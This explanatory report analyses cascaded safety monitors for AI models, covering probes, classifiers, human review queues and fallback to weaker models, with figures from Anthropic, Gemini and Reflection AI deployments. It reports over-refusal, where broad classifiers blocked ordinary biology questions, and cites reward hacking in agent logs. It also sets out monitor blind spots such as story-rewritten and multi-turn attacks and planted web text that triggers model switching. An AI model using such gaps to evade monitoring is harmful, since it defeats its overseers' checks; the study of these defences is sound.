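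Suppose 1,000 of a million requests are attacks. A first stage that uses little compute catches 95% of them and flags 5% of the harmless requests, so it escalates 950 attacks and 49,950 harmless requests. The second stage confirms 90% of the attacks it receives and wrongly confirms 1% of the harmless requests. The system then refuses 855 attacks and about 500 harmless requests. Refusing every request the first stage flagged would have stopped 95 more attacks but also refused about 49,450 more harmless requests.

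In general, if the first stage has recall r₁ and false positive rate f₁, and the second has r₂ and f₂ on the items it receives, then

recall = r₁ × r₂

false positive rate = f₁ × f₂

cost per item = c₁ + s × c₂

where c₁ and c₂ are the costs of running each stage and s is the share of items that the first stage escalates. An operator has to measure r₂ and f₂ on escalated items. The harmless requests that reach the second stage tend to look suspicious, so a checker that wrongly flags 1% of ordinary requests may wrongly flag far more of these.

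The system's recall can't exceed r₁, the recall of the first stage. In the example, 50 attacks never reach the second stage, so improving that stage wouldn't catch them. The first threshold should therefore depend mainly on recall.

McKenzie and colleagues tested a cascade for detecting high-stakes conversations, such as those involving medical advice, where a model's output could have serious consequences. They ran a probe on every conversation, sent those with scores nearest the median to a language model, and averaged the two scores for those they sent. At a 1% false positive rate, the probe alone caught 43% of high-stakes conversations, while the best language-model monitor caught 55%. The probe caught far more at false positive rates of 20% to 40%, which only a first stage could tolerate.

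Using a fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 40% of the conversations worked as well as using it on all of them. When a language model was more accurate than the probe, a cascade of the two typically matched the language model's accuracy with a third to a half of the compute. But no cascade beat the strongest monitor, a prompted Llama-3.3-70B that checked every conversation.

Checking conversations with scores near the median worked partly because half of the test conversations were high-stakes, so the hard cases lay near the middle of the ranking. High-stakes conversations are rarer in live traffic, so the median conversation would probably be an ordinary one, and the system would check the wrong conversations.

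Some of the probe's mistakes should be easy for a second stage to fix. One question about collecting a food delivery through emergency exit doors scored high only because it contained the word "emergency". A language model that processes the whole question could probably clear it.

### A probe and a classifier on Claude's traffic

Anthropic first built its cascade to reduce computation. Cunningham and colleagues had replaced separate classifiers for requests and responses with a single classifier that judges each response together with the request. This roughly halved the rate at which testers found serious weaknesses, but it took 50% more computation. The team then added a first-stage classifier about a third of the size, which escalated about 10% of traffic to the larger one.

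If the larger classifier uses 1 unit of compute per exchange, this cascade uses 1/3 + 0.10, or about 0.43 units. The small classifier accounts for 77% of that because it runs on everything, so further savings required a first stage that uses less compute. The final system uses a linear probe on Claude's own activations, which takes almost no compute to run, and escalates about 5.5% of traffic. It therefore uses about 0.055 units, an eighth of what the earlier cascade used.

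The probe has to score a response while Claude is still writing it, but its training labels apply to whole exchanges. A harmful response may start with several harmless sentences, and ordinary training would push the probe to give those a high score too. To avoid this, Cunningham and colleagues averaged the probe's scores over 16 tokens and weighted the training penalty at each position t by

w_t = exp(z_t) / Σ exp(z_k)

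Here z_t is the averaged score at that position, before σ converts it to a value between 0 and 1. The sum runs over all positions k. Positions with low scores get almost no weight, so the probe can score a harmless opening low without much penalty. In a harmless exchange, most of the penalty falls on the highest score, the one that could trigger a false flag. The averaging also keeps one odd token from causing a whole response to be flagged.

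On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier attack tests, the probe did better than the small classifier and nearly as well as the larger one. It also flagged more benign scientific requests, which is a good reason not to let it refuse requests on its own.

When the probe escalates an exchange, a classifier built on Claude Haiku 4.5 scores it too, and the system combines the two:

z_final = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_classifier

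Suppose the system refuses when the result is above 0. A probe score of 2 and a classifier score of −4 give −0.7, so the response continues. If the classifier's score is −1, the result is 0.65 and the system refuses, although the classifier alone would have allowed the response. The decision therefore depends on both scores.

Cunningham and colleagues tested the system in a shadow deployment on live Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, recording its decisions without acting on them. Out of every million exchanges, the probe escalated about 55,000, and the final score would have led to about 500 refusals. The second stage therefore cleared about 99% of what it received. Refusing everything the probe flagged would have produced about 110 times as many refusals.

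The 500 is an upper limit on wrongful refusals, since some of those exchanges may have warranted refusal. Shadow results alone don't show how many did.

The table compares the four designs. A serious weakness here means an attack that got answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions, each with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| System | Computation | Serious weaknesses found | Live traffic refused |
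|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and response classifiers | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier combined | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The cost saving is the best supported of these results. Sharma and colleagues' original classifiers added about 23% to the cost of running Claude. If the system in the first row added about as much, the final system adds less than 1%. Part of the saving comes from newer models and better engineering, which alone cut the cost of the larger classifier to a third.

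The evidence that the final system is also the hardest to break is much weaker, because testers found only one weakness in it. If each attempt had the same small chance of success as an attempt on the earlier cascade, testers would still have found at most one weakness about half the time. Even at the first system's rate, this would happen about 12% of the time. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system without finding an attack that got comparably detailed answers to all eight questions. Experts outside the paid testing programme found such attacks against the earlier cascade, but needed substantial effort and automated tools.

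### Checking only the middle scores on Gemini

In Anthropic's design, a high probe score always leads to a second check. In Kramár and colleagues' cascade for cyberattack requests, the probe passes anything that scores below a lower threshold and flags anything above an upper one, and a language model decides the rest. The upper threshold probably saves few model calls in live traffic, where attacks are rare. Most of the saving comes from the harmless requests that the probe clears.

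When the probe sent about 8% of cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the cascade had a lower weighted error than either the probe or Flash alone. Kramár and colleagues also report that a cascade beat Flash at roughly a fiftieth of its cost. Sending 8% of average-length prompts to Flash would cost about a twelfth as much as sending all of them, so the two figures probably describe different settings, or the prompts sent to Flash were unusually short.

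The confidence intervals are wide and overlap in most settings. The results are therefore stronger evidence that a cascade can match a language model with far less computation, and weaker evidence that it is more accurate.

Sending too many cases to the language model raised the error again. This can happen because the two checkers have different weaknesses, and a case that the probe would have judged correctly gives the language model an opportunity to get it wrong. These are the error rates when each works alone:

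| Error | Probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| False flags on ordinary short prompts | 0.7% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| False flags on long harmless prompts | 1.2% | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| False flags on short benign security questions | 6.7% | 14.1% | 6.7% |
| Missed short attacks | 8.6% | 8.6% | 16.0% |
| Missed long attacks | 3.0% | 6.1% | 13.4% |
| Missed attacks spread over several turns | 26.3% | 13.5% | 20.9% |
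| Missed attacks that use known jailbreaks | 2.4% | 8.7% | 10.6% |
| Missed attacks rewritten as stories | 42.5% | 20.7% | 33.9% |

Flash also made a better second stage than Pro at every level of cost, even though Pro is the more capable model and the cost estimate favoured it by leaving out its reasoning tokens. Given the same instructions, Pro flagged fewer inputs of every kind, including every kind of attack. Neither model returned a score, so there was no threshold to lower to make Pro flag more. An operator choosing a second stage should compare the candidates on labelled cases rather than assume that the most capable model is the best checker.

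### When the stages make different errors

Averaging two scores works best when their errors are unrelated. Suppose each score's errors follow a bell curve, and bad items score three standard deviations higher than good ones on average. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, either detector alone has a recall of 46%. Averaging two of them gives the following:

| Correlation between the two detectors' errors | Recall of the averaged score |
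|---|---|
| 1 (identical errors) | 46% |
| 0.9 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 65% |
| 0 (unrelated errors) | 88% |

If two detectors make unrelated errors, a harmless request that gets a high score from one will usually get an ordinary score from the other, and averaging the two scores brings it back below the threshold. Two nearly identical detectors make the same mistakes, so adding the second helps very little.

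Cunningham and colleagues found this pattern on their attack data. The probe's scores correlated less with the Haiku-based classifier's scores than the small classifier's did. Combining the probe with the Haiku-based classifier let through far fewer attacks than using either alone, while combining the two classifiers helped only modestly. They chose the weights on the same data they used for testing, which makes the result look better, but equal weights did almost as well. McKenzie and colleagues found that averaging their probe's scores with those of a fine-tuned Gemma-3-1B improved the result, even though the Gemma model was less accurate than the probe.

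If the system refuses only when both stages separately flag an item, it catches fewer attacks when the stages' misses are unrelated, because an attack only has to get past one of them. Two stages with 90% recall each would catch 81% of attacks if their misses were unrelated, and 90% if they missed the same ones. Adding the stages' scores avoids some of this loss, since strong evidence from one can make up for weak evidence from the other.

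No method of combining scores helps with an attack that both stages score as harmless. On the story attacks in the table, the probe missed 42% and Flash missed 21%. If those misses were unrelated, about 9% of the attacks would get past both. If every attack that got past Flash also got past the probe, 21% would get past both. The cascade could miss even more, because a story that scores below the lower threshold never reaches Flash.

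Shared training data is a likely reason for two checkers to miss the same cases. Cunningham and colleagues trained their probe on the same exchanges as their classifiers, with labels from another classifier built on Claude. If those exchanges leave out some kind of misuse, or the labels treat it as harmless, both stages may pass it. The same can happen with factual claims. A larger model that learned a wrong birth year from the same web pages as the first model will confirm the error, but a scan of the birth certificate could correct it.

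### A probe that outperformed text monitors

A cascade usually relies on the second stage being more accurate than the probe, but Alfano and colleagues at Reflection AI report an exception. Their probe for cyber misuse is recurrent: it keeps a running summary of the conversation and updates it at every token, so the score for an agent's command can depend on a much earlier request. The probe has about 350,000 parameters, compared with 501 billion in the model it monitors.

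They compared it with text monitors, which are language models that judge the written conversation. Both methods had thresholds meant to flag at most 5% of harmless validation sessions, or 1% in a stricter test. Kimi K3 was the best text monitor at the 5% setting.

| Result on test data | Probe, 5% setting | Kimi K3, 5% setting | Probe, 1% setting | Kimi K3, 1% setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful chunks caught | 93.1% | 72.7% | 65.0% | 27.7% |
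| Harmless chunks flagged | 10.8% | 7.2% | 1.6% | 0.9% |
| Harmful sessions caught | 94.1% | 92.6% | 80.2% | 64.9% |
| Harmless sessions flagged | 5.4% | 5.9% | 1.0% | 1.2% |

At the 5% setting, the probe led by 20 points in finding the harmful parts of a session, but by only 1.5 points in identifying harmful sessions. The larger gap matters for a system that has to stop a particular command, but much less for one that sends whole sessions to a reviewer. At the 1% setting, the probe was clearly ahead on both measures.

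The probe also flagged more harmless chunks, mostly in harmful sessions. It flagged 21% of the harmless chunks in those sessions, compared with 0.8% of chunks in entirely harmless sessions. When Alfano and colleagues inspected some of the disputed chunks by hand, many appeared to contain harm that the labels had missed.

The comparison favours the probe because it was trained on about a million chunks labelled by the same process that produced the test labels. Kimi K3 and the other text monitors were general-purpose models that were given a written policy and called once per chunk. A text classifier trained on the same labels might close much of the gap.

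The three text monitors also did better than the probe on some other tests. On single requests about cyberattacks, they ranked harmful requests above benign ones more accurately at false positive rates below 10%. At the 5% setting, they each flagged at most 0.09% of ordinary coding sessions, compared with the probe's 0.56%, although they scored whole sessions while the probe scored individual tokens.

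Alfano and colleagues didn't test a cascade, but their figures imply that if Kimi K3 had to confirm every flag at the 5% setting, the system could catch no more than 72.7% of harmful chunks. Confirmation would remove some false flags, but also at least a fifth of the correct ones.

They also replayed successful attacks that an outside firm's automated tester had made on the unmonitored model. At the 5% setting, the probe would have cut the share of attempts that succeeded unflagged from 8.27% to 0.56%. For 16 of the 88 harmful goals, at least one attack would still have succeeded without a flag. The tester had no feedback from the probe, so an attacker who could see the probe's effects might do better.

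Timing limits what any second stage can prevent. The probe raised its first flag by the end of the first harmful chunk in 66% of harmful sessions, and later than that in 28%. By then an agent may already have run a harmful command. Holding back text until the scores arrive also raised the median wait for the first token from 288 to 385 milliseconds, with 64 simultaneous users and no extra hardware.

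### What reaches human reviewers

A person can check context that a classifier doesn't have, such as a customer's stated business or the history of an account, but takes far longer. At five minutes per review, reviewing the 500 refusals per million exchanges in Anthropic's cascade would take about 42 hours, and reviewing the 55,000 exchanges that the probe escalated would take almost 4,600 hours. Automated stages therefore have to remove most flags before people see them.

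Anthropic has Claude judge each conversation immediately after responding, and this self-assessment helps decide which conversations human reviewers see. Zhang and colleagues found that Claude Fable 5's self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger prompted classifier flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a 1% false positive rate. These figures measure agreement with another model, so a harmful conversation that both missed wouldn't lower them.

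Even a 1% false positive rate produces a long queue. Suppose 1,000 of a million conversations are harmful. Self-assessment would correctly flag 780 and wrongly flag 9,990, so only about 7% of the flags would be right. Reviewing them all at five minutes each would take about 900 hours. The priority score lets reviewers start with the most serious cases, and a one-sentence explanation with each flag should shorten the review.

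Grouping flags by account shortens the queue much more. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), describes how Anthropic groups flags by organisation each night and sends accounts with several high-risk flags in one day to its safety team. If false flags are independent, an innocent account with 20 conversations a day has an 18% chance of at least one false flag but a 0.1% chance of three or more. An account with five harmful conversations has a 93% chance of at least three correct flags. In practice, false flags aren't independent. For example, a security researcher whose work always looks suspicious could be flagged every day.

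凤凰网 reports that self-assessment adds less than 2% to the computation for each response but works poorly as an immediate block, lowering attackers' success rate only from 79% to 54% in a test. A block shows attackers which wording triggered it, so they can reword their requests until one gets through. Later review gives them no such feedback, but the user already has the response. It therefore suits misuse that continues over many conversations, such as fraud, better than requests where one answer could do great harm.

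It uncovered more than 100,000 violations involving child abuse by a single customer, which Anthropic reported to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, according to 凤凰网. It also seems to recognise kinds of misuse that its training left out. It still caught at least 80% of fraud cases when Anthropic removed all examples of fraud from the training data.

Using the same model to answer and assess is risky. O’Shei (2026), in *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context*, points out that a prompt that persuades Claude to help may also affect its judgement of the conversation. A small separate classifier understands less of the context, but the prompt hasn't already influenced it. O’Shei expects operators to pair self-assessment with fixed rules that the model's reasoning can't override.

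Reviewers' queues grow sharply as their spare time runs out. For a single reviewer, with flags arriving at random and review times varying widely, a standard result gives the average wait before a review starts as

wait = t × u / (1 − u)

where t is the average time per review and u is the share of the reviewer's time that reviews take up. With five-minute reviews, the wait is 5 minutes when u is 50%, 45 minutes at 90% and more than eight hours at 99%. Above 100% the backlog grows without limit. A small increase in false flags can therefore cause a long delay for a team that is already busy, which is serious if an agent is waiting for approval.

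False alarms also take up much of reviewers' time. OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms* reports a study in which AI models caught about 98% of reward hacking in agents' logs but raised 1.5 false alarms for every real catch. If misbehaviour were ten times rarer and the detectors worked equally well, there would be at least 15 false alarms for every real catch.

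People make mistakes when they work through such queues quickly. *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* (Wauters, 2026) analysed a browser game in which players approved or denied an AI agent's commands under time pressure. Over about 409,000 decisions, the average player missed a third of the threats, and 7% of players approved everything. Only 21% caught every threat while blocking no more than a fifth of the safe commands. Players approved obviously destructive commands 12% of the time.

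The game measured performance under time pressure, not fatigue, and the players weren't professional reviewers. About 34% of the commands were threats, and players knew they were being tested. Reviewers who see hundreds of false alarms for each real case may be less alert, though they may also have more time and better information. If reviewers missed a third of the real cases passed to them, a detector with 78% recall would lead to action on only 52% of all real cases.

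Reviewers can save time by checking samples of a model's judgements. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* describes safety evaluations in which models grade Claude's responses and people check the grading.

A short queue can also mean that flags aren't arriving. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes such a failure. *AI AgentSecurity & Supply Chain* (2026) traces it to a setting meant for internal testing, which turned off the classifier's blocks and logs, so suspicious conversations were neither stopped nor recorded for review. Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 scan the conversations it had kept. People then checked 62 that the scan had marked as high-risk and that didn't come from authorised attack tests, and found no misuse in which Claude had given an attacker usable help. Regularly sending known test cases through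 the system would reveal this kind of failure much sooner and also show how many real cases the reviewers miss.

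## Handing flagged requests to another model

Some requests remain ambiguous after every check. A question about how a virus enters cells may come from a vaccine researcher or from someone planning an attack. If the system hands the question to a less capable model, the researcher still gets an answer, but an attacker doesn't get the help that only the stronger model could give.

Anthropic adopted this remedy on a large scale with Claude Fable 5, released on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 is the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which has some safeguards removed and which Anthropic offers only to vetted partners. Fable 5's classifiers look for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for distillation, which means training another model on Claude's outputs. At launch, Claude Opus 4.8 answered the requests they flagged, and the app told the user. Anthropic reported that fewer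 than 5% of sessions involved any fallback, and called an answer from Opus a far better experience than a refusal from Fable.

Fallback protects against misuse only where the stronger model is much better at the dangerous task. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports a large gap in a cybersecurity test in which models tried to turn known Firefox crashes into working exploits. Without safeguards, Mythos 5 succeeded in 88.4% of attempts and Opus 4.8 in 8.8%. Opus 4.8 also has its own safeguards, so it may still refuse a request that reaches it through fallback.

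At least one of Fable 5's triggers, the cybersecurity safeguard, uses the model's activations. It is a cascade that starts with a probe, like the one Cunningham and colleagues built. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes the biology classifiers only as smaller automated AI systems, which could work from the text alone. Fable 5 provides good evidence of how fallback affects users, but only part of that evidence concerns internal detectors.

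### A milder remedy and a broader trigger

Suppose that giving an attacker the strong model's help does 10,000 units of harm, refusing a legitimate user does 10, and giving that user a weaker model's answer does 1. Suppose also that neither a refusal nor the weaker answer is useful to an attacker. A system that can only refuse should then refuse when the chance of misuse is above 10/10,010, or about 0.1%. A system that can hand the request to the weaker model should do so above 1/10,001, or about 0.01%, so it can flag requests that are about a tenth as likely to be misuse. This reasoning fails if the weaker model's answer also helps the attacker, because the extra flags then prevent little harm.

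Anthropic widened the trigger most in biology. Its earlier models blocked a narrow set of questions related to biological weapons, but Anthropic was no longer certain this was enough. In one test, Mythos-class models had beaten specialised protein models at predicting how a genetic change affects the assembly of a virus's shell. That skill is useful for gene therapy but could also help someone design a dangerous virus. Fable 5 therefore sent most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8. Anthropic said that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months.

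The cybersecurity classifiers also flagged many requests that Anthropic knew were probably harmless. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls these requests a "safety margin" and says Fable 5's margin was much larger than at any earlier launch. Someone who gets past the classifier may then get help only with requests in the margin, where that help does little damage.

According to Anthropic, Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one, though much less capable models could do the same. The US government nevertheless imposed export controls on 12 June, and Anthropic suspended the model for everyone. When Fable 5 returned on 1 July, a new classifier blocked the researchers' technique in over 99% of cases, but it also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

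### What the broad trigger caught

*Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, a small unsigned test from June 2026, shows how far the biology trigger reached. It used 120 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, 15 from each of eight subjects.

| Subject | Questions blocked on Fable 5 |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 of 15 |
| Virology | 11 of 15 |
| College chemistry | 9 of 15 |
| College medicine | 8 of 15 |
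| Computer security | 0 of 15 |
| High-school mathematics, philosophy and econometrics | 0 of 45 |

Opus 4.8 answered all 120 questions. One of the blocked questions asked about natural selection in giraffes. The classifier seems to have responded to biological subject matter in general, although 15 questions per subject are too few to show that it was stricter on school biology than on virology. For blocked questions, the tester got error messages instead of answers from Opus, so in this setup a false flag had the same effect as a refusal.

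In August, Anthropic rewrote the rules for what the biology classifier should flag, then retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, biology fallbacks fell by about 85%. Unless the new classifier misses more harmful requests than the old one did, most of the earlier fallbacks were for questions that Anthropic now considers safe for Fable to answer. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to an Opus model, which rules out Fable for much professional research.

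The cybersecurity trigger became narrower too. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports about 60% fewer cyber interventions per session in Claude Code, its coding tool. Part of that drop came from a policy change that lets Fable 5.1 search for software vulnerabilities but not write exploits for them. According to Anthropic, Claude Opus 5's cyber safeguards match Fable 5's except that they allow work on vulnerabilities in source code, and *Introducing Claude Opus 5* gives an expected reduction of about 85% in how often they intervene. So a large share of Fable 5's cyber flags probably fell on people looking for flaws in code, many of whom wanted to fix them.

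### Test scores from two models

Fallback also makes a model harder to measure, because a benchmark score may combine answers from two models. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that in independent testing, Fable 5 refused 9% of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. With Opus 4.8 answering the questions Fable 5 refused, the combined score was 53%, the highest recorded at the time.

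A rough calculation shows how much the choice of remedy affects such a score. In Anthropic's own tests without tools, Mythos 5 scored 59.0% on this exam and Opus 4.8 scored 49.8%. If the flagged 9% of questions were typical, sending them to Opus would lower the score by 0.09 × 9.2, or about 0.8 points, while counting them as wrong would lower it by 0.09 × 59, or about 5.3 points.

The effect is much larger in subjects that the classifiers flag often. Vals AI, a testing company, scored Fable 5 at 93.2% on the graduate science questions of GPQA Diamond with fallback, and at 55.6% with refusals counted as failures. Opus must have supplied the other 37.6 points, so the classifiers flagged at least that share of the questions. The company's overall index barely moved, from 75.1% to 74.9%, so it is a poor guide to the service that someone using the model mainly for science would get.

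The higher score measures the product a user gets with fallback switched on, and the lower score measures what a developer gets without it.

### Safeguards that users could not see

At launch, Fable 5 also restricted work on frontier model development, such as building the systems that train large language models or designing chips for them. Fable 5 still answered these requests itself rather than handing them to another model, but the safeguards made its answers less effective by altering the prompt, steering the activations or fine-tuning a small set of parameters. The system didn't tell the user. Willison (2026), a software developer's blog, preserves the system card's original wording, which Anthropic later replaced.

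Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. If those organisations sent an average amount of traffic, about 30% of their requests would be affected. They were probably heavier users than most, so the true share was lower, but it must have been far above 0.03%.

The restriction was meant to avoid speeding up other developers who might build equally risky systems without comparable safeguards. Anthropic later explained why it had hidden the restriction in a statement from its ClaudeDevs account on X (quoted in Willison, 2026). It said that people can probe a visible safeguard, so making one robust enough takes time. Keeping the safeguard invisible, it said, allowed a narrower target and let Anthropic release the model quickly with very few false positives.

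This argument has some merit, since a notice helps attackers find wording that gets through, just as a block does. But hiding the safeguard makes each false positive more harmful. Users who see a notice can rephrase the question, try another model or complain, while users who unknowingly get weakened code may spend days looking for a fault in their own work. Outsiders also couldn't check that false positives were rare, because they couldn't tell when a request had been flagged.

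Weakening a model while it works can also have side effects. Anthropic reports that early prototypes caused repeated reasoning failures and signs of distress in the model, although the released version did not increase signs of distress.

Researchers objected within hours of the launch. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) quotes several of them. Dean Ball, a former White House policy adviser, called the policy "secret sabotage" and thought it strengthened the view that AI companies use safety to justify monopoly. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI objected that Anthropic would use its best model for frontier research while hindering everyone else who tried to do the same.

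Howard's objection applies equally to a visible restriction, but other critics objected mainly to the secrecy. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* accepts that Anthropic was entitled to use the visible filters, though they were frustrating, and calls the hidden filter the damaging part. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* considers the restriction itself legitimate but says hiding it was a serious mistake.

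Anthropic reversed the policy on 10 June, the day after the launch. It apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff" and promised that flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8. A spokesperson also warned Goldman that users might see more false positives while the company refined the classifiers. This fits the ClaudeDevs explanation, because a trigger that people can probe needs a wider safety margin. The change thus made mistakes more frequent but also visible, so users could at least report them. Anthropic gave no figure for the increase, so it is hard to judge how much the disclosure worsened the service.

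OpenAI had already faced complaints about switching models. In September 2025, it announced that ChatGPT would send some sensitive conversations, such as those showing acute distress, to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had selected. The aim was to handle these conversations better, rather than to limit dangerous help. Later that month, users who preferred GPT-4o noticed the switches and complained about losing the model they had chosen. OpenAI replied that the routing applied message by message and that ChatGPT would name the active model if asked. In February 2026, OpenAI also began rerouting some requests that looked like a cybersecurity risk from its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex to the less capable GPT-5.2, and some developers complained that they got no notice.

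### Notices, an off switch and a bill

Anthropic's later models treat each category separately. The table draws on the launch post, Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, and Anthropic's corresponding help page for Opus 5 and Opus 5.5.

| Flagged request | Fable 5 at launch | Fable 5.1 | Opus 5 | Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive cybersecurity | Opus 4.8 answers | Opus 4.8 answers | Opus 4.8 answers | Opus 4.8 answers |
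| Biology and chemistry | Opus 4.8 answers | Opus 5 answers | No fallback; similar safeguards to Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 answers |
| Frontier model development | Weakened answer without notice, soon replaced by fallback | An Opus model answers | No restriction of this kind | Opus 5 answers |
| Distillation | Opus 4.8 answers | An Opus model answers | Blocked | Blocked |

In the apps, a notice explains each switch, and a label on the answer names the model that wrote it. Users can turn off automatic switching. If they do, a flag pauses the conversation, and they can edit the message or send it to a less capable model.

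Developers who build on Claude have to set up fallback themselves. Otherwise, a flagged request returns a refusal with a reason. Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026) explain in *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* that if a request is flagged before any text has streamed, the stream starts with the fallback model's answer and no event marks the switch. Later turns can go directly to the fallback model, also without a marker in the text. The response still records which model answered, but developers have to read that record and decide whether to show it to their users.

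In June, Anthropic did not charge for requests that it blocked before any output. By September, it charged for them in biology, distillation and frontier model development, to disrupt coordinated attacks on the safeguards. Anthropic says these categories have its lowest false positive rates. Charging makes it more expensive to probe a visible safeguard, which partly addresses Anthropic's reason for hiding one. But a biologist whose request is wrongly flagged may pay for both the blocked request and the weaker answer, minus a credit for reprocessing the conversation.

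Anthropic has two verification programmes for people whose legitimate work keeps triggering flags, one for defensive cybersecurity and one for the life sciences. Verification adds information that a classifier lacks about who is asking and why. Organisations already in the cybersecurity programme can use Opus 5 with fewer restrictions, but the programme doesn't yet include Opus 5.5.

Anthropic doesn't explain why Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 block distillation outright instead of falling back to another model. One plausible reason is that Opus 4.8's reasoning could still help train a competing model, even though Opus 4.8 is far worse than Mythos 5 at writing exploits. Anthropic notes that distillation often runs through thousands of fake accounts, so automatic fallback would supply that training data on a large scale. Ordinary users lose little, because they can still ask Claude to explain its reasoning,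 just not to repeat it word for word.

### One flag in a task that runs for hours

Anthropic's figure of under 5% is a share of sessions, and a session may be a single question or an agent's work for a whole day. Suppose a session of ten requests has a 5% chance of a flag and every request has the same risk. A task of 200 requests then has a 64% chance of at least one flag.

A single flag can affect many later requests because the conversation stays on the weaker fallback model after a switch. In the 200-request task, each request has about a 0.5% chance of triggering a flag, but the weaker model would do about 38% of the work on average. A user can switch back to the stronger model, but the original request is still in the conversation and may trigger the classifier again.

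Real flags depend heavily on the subject, so most long tasks are probably safer than this and a few are much worse. On SWE-bench Pro, which tests ordinary software problems, Fable 5 scored 80.0% and the less restricted Mythos 5 scored 80.3%, according to Anthropic. The gap was wider on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests work on a command line. Mythos 5 scored 88.0%, Fable 5 84.3% and Opus 4.8 82.7%. In that test, 20.9% of Fable 5's attempts hit a flag and ran on Opus 4.8 from then on.

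Fable's score fell by 3.7 points, which is most of Mythos's advantage over Opus. It would have fallen by about 1.1 points if the handover had lowered scores on the flagged attempts only by the average gap between the two models. Mythos may have had an unusually large lead on the flagged tasks, or the handover may have disrupted the work. Chance could also explain part of the difference.

A long task also gives the classifiers more text that could trigger them, because they check everything the model reads, including files, search results and stored memories. An agent that opens a security bulletin while fixing a website could be switched to the weaker model even if its user never mentioned security. Someone might also be able to plant text on a web page to trigger this switch in any agent that visits it.

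Flags can also come late. In ExploitBench, a model has up to 300 turns to build an attack on the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Fable 5's safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts, but only after 27 turns on average. The unflagged turns probably helped little with the attack, since Anthropic reports that Fable made no progress on its cyber evaluations when the classifiers blocked it without a fallback. In general, though, a late handover can pass the stronger model's partial work to the weaker one, because the fallback model continues from the text already written when a flag interrupts an answer.

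The best setting for a long task depends on whether anyone is watching it. If switching is turned off, a flag at midnight can leave an agent idle until morning. Turning it on keeps the agent working, but the weaker model may end up doing most of the job. Bricken and colleagues explain that dividing the work among several agents reduces the weaker model's share, because only the agent that receives the flag changes model. However, each agent's calls need their own fallback setting, and an agent without one can still stop with a refusal.

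## Testing the whole pipeline

A very accurate detector can still make a system worse. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to predict from an agent's steps whether the agent would fail its task. The predictions had an AUROC of 0.94 on tasks left out of training. But when the system undid the agent's last step and had it try again each time the detector flagged a likely failure, one agent's success rate on HotpotQA fell from 64% to about 38%. Nearly all the damage came from flags on the first two steps, when the agent was about to answer correctly. After a step was undone, the agent often dropped the right answer and started searching, which set off more flags.

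A pipeline can also do well when its detector signal is poor. In Moskvoretskii and colleagues' comparison of search triggers, a system called DRAGIN had the highest accuracy on 2WikiMultihopQA, at 45.6%. Yet its signal was no better than chance at separating questions the model could answer from those it couldn't (AUROC 0.46). DRAGIN averaged 2.9 searches per question, so its advantage probably came from the searches themselves.

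A test of the whole pipeline has to count the errors in the final answer, because errors can enter when the detector picks the wrong items, when the remedy fails on the right ones, and when the model writes the result into that answer.

### An outcome table

The numbers in this table are invented and describe 20 answers with 50 claims each. As in the earlier batch, 100 of the 1,000 claims are false, and the detector flags 70 of the false ones and 90 of the true ones.

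| Outcome (invented numbers) | Hard filter | Search and rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| True claims left alone | 810 | 889 |
| True claims damaged | 90 | 11 |
| False claims repaired | 0 | 42 |
| False claims removed without a replacement | 70 | 12 |
| False claims missed or still false | 30 | 46 |
| Added delay per answer | None | 6 seconds |
| Added cost for the batch | Almost none | $2.00 |

In the second column, the search confirms 84 of the 90 true claims that the detector flagged. Of the other six, the system deletes two and replaces four with false ones. Of the 70 flagged false claims, the system corrects 42, deletes 12, and leaves 16 false because the search found a bad source or the wrong fact. The model then rewrites each answer to fit the changes, which makes five unflagged true claims false.

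The finished text has 55 false claims and 931 true ones with the remedy, compared with 30 false and 810 true with the filter. The filter is better only if a false claim does more than about five times as much harm as losing a true one. Both columns use the same detector, so we can't choose between them by its accuracy. Even a perfect detector would leave about 23 of the 100 false claims if the search still failed on 16 out of every 70.

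An operator fills in the table by running the same prompts with the remedy on and off and labeling the claims in both sets of answers. The two versions of a long answer diverge after the first change, so the operator should also compare the total number of false claims per answer. In Prasad and colleagues' system, much of the improvement came from preventing later false claims, which a count of flagged claims would miss.

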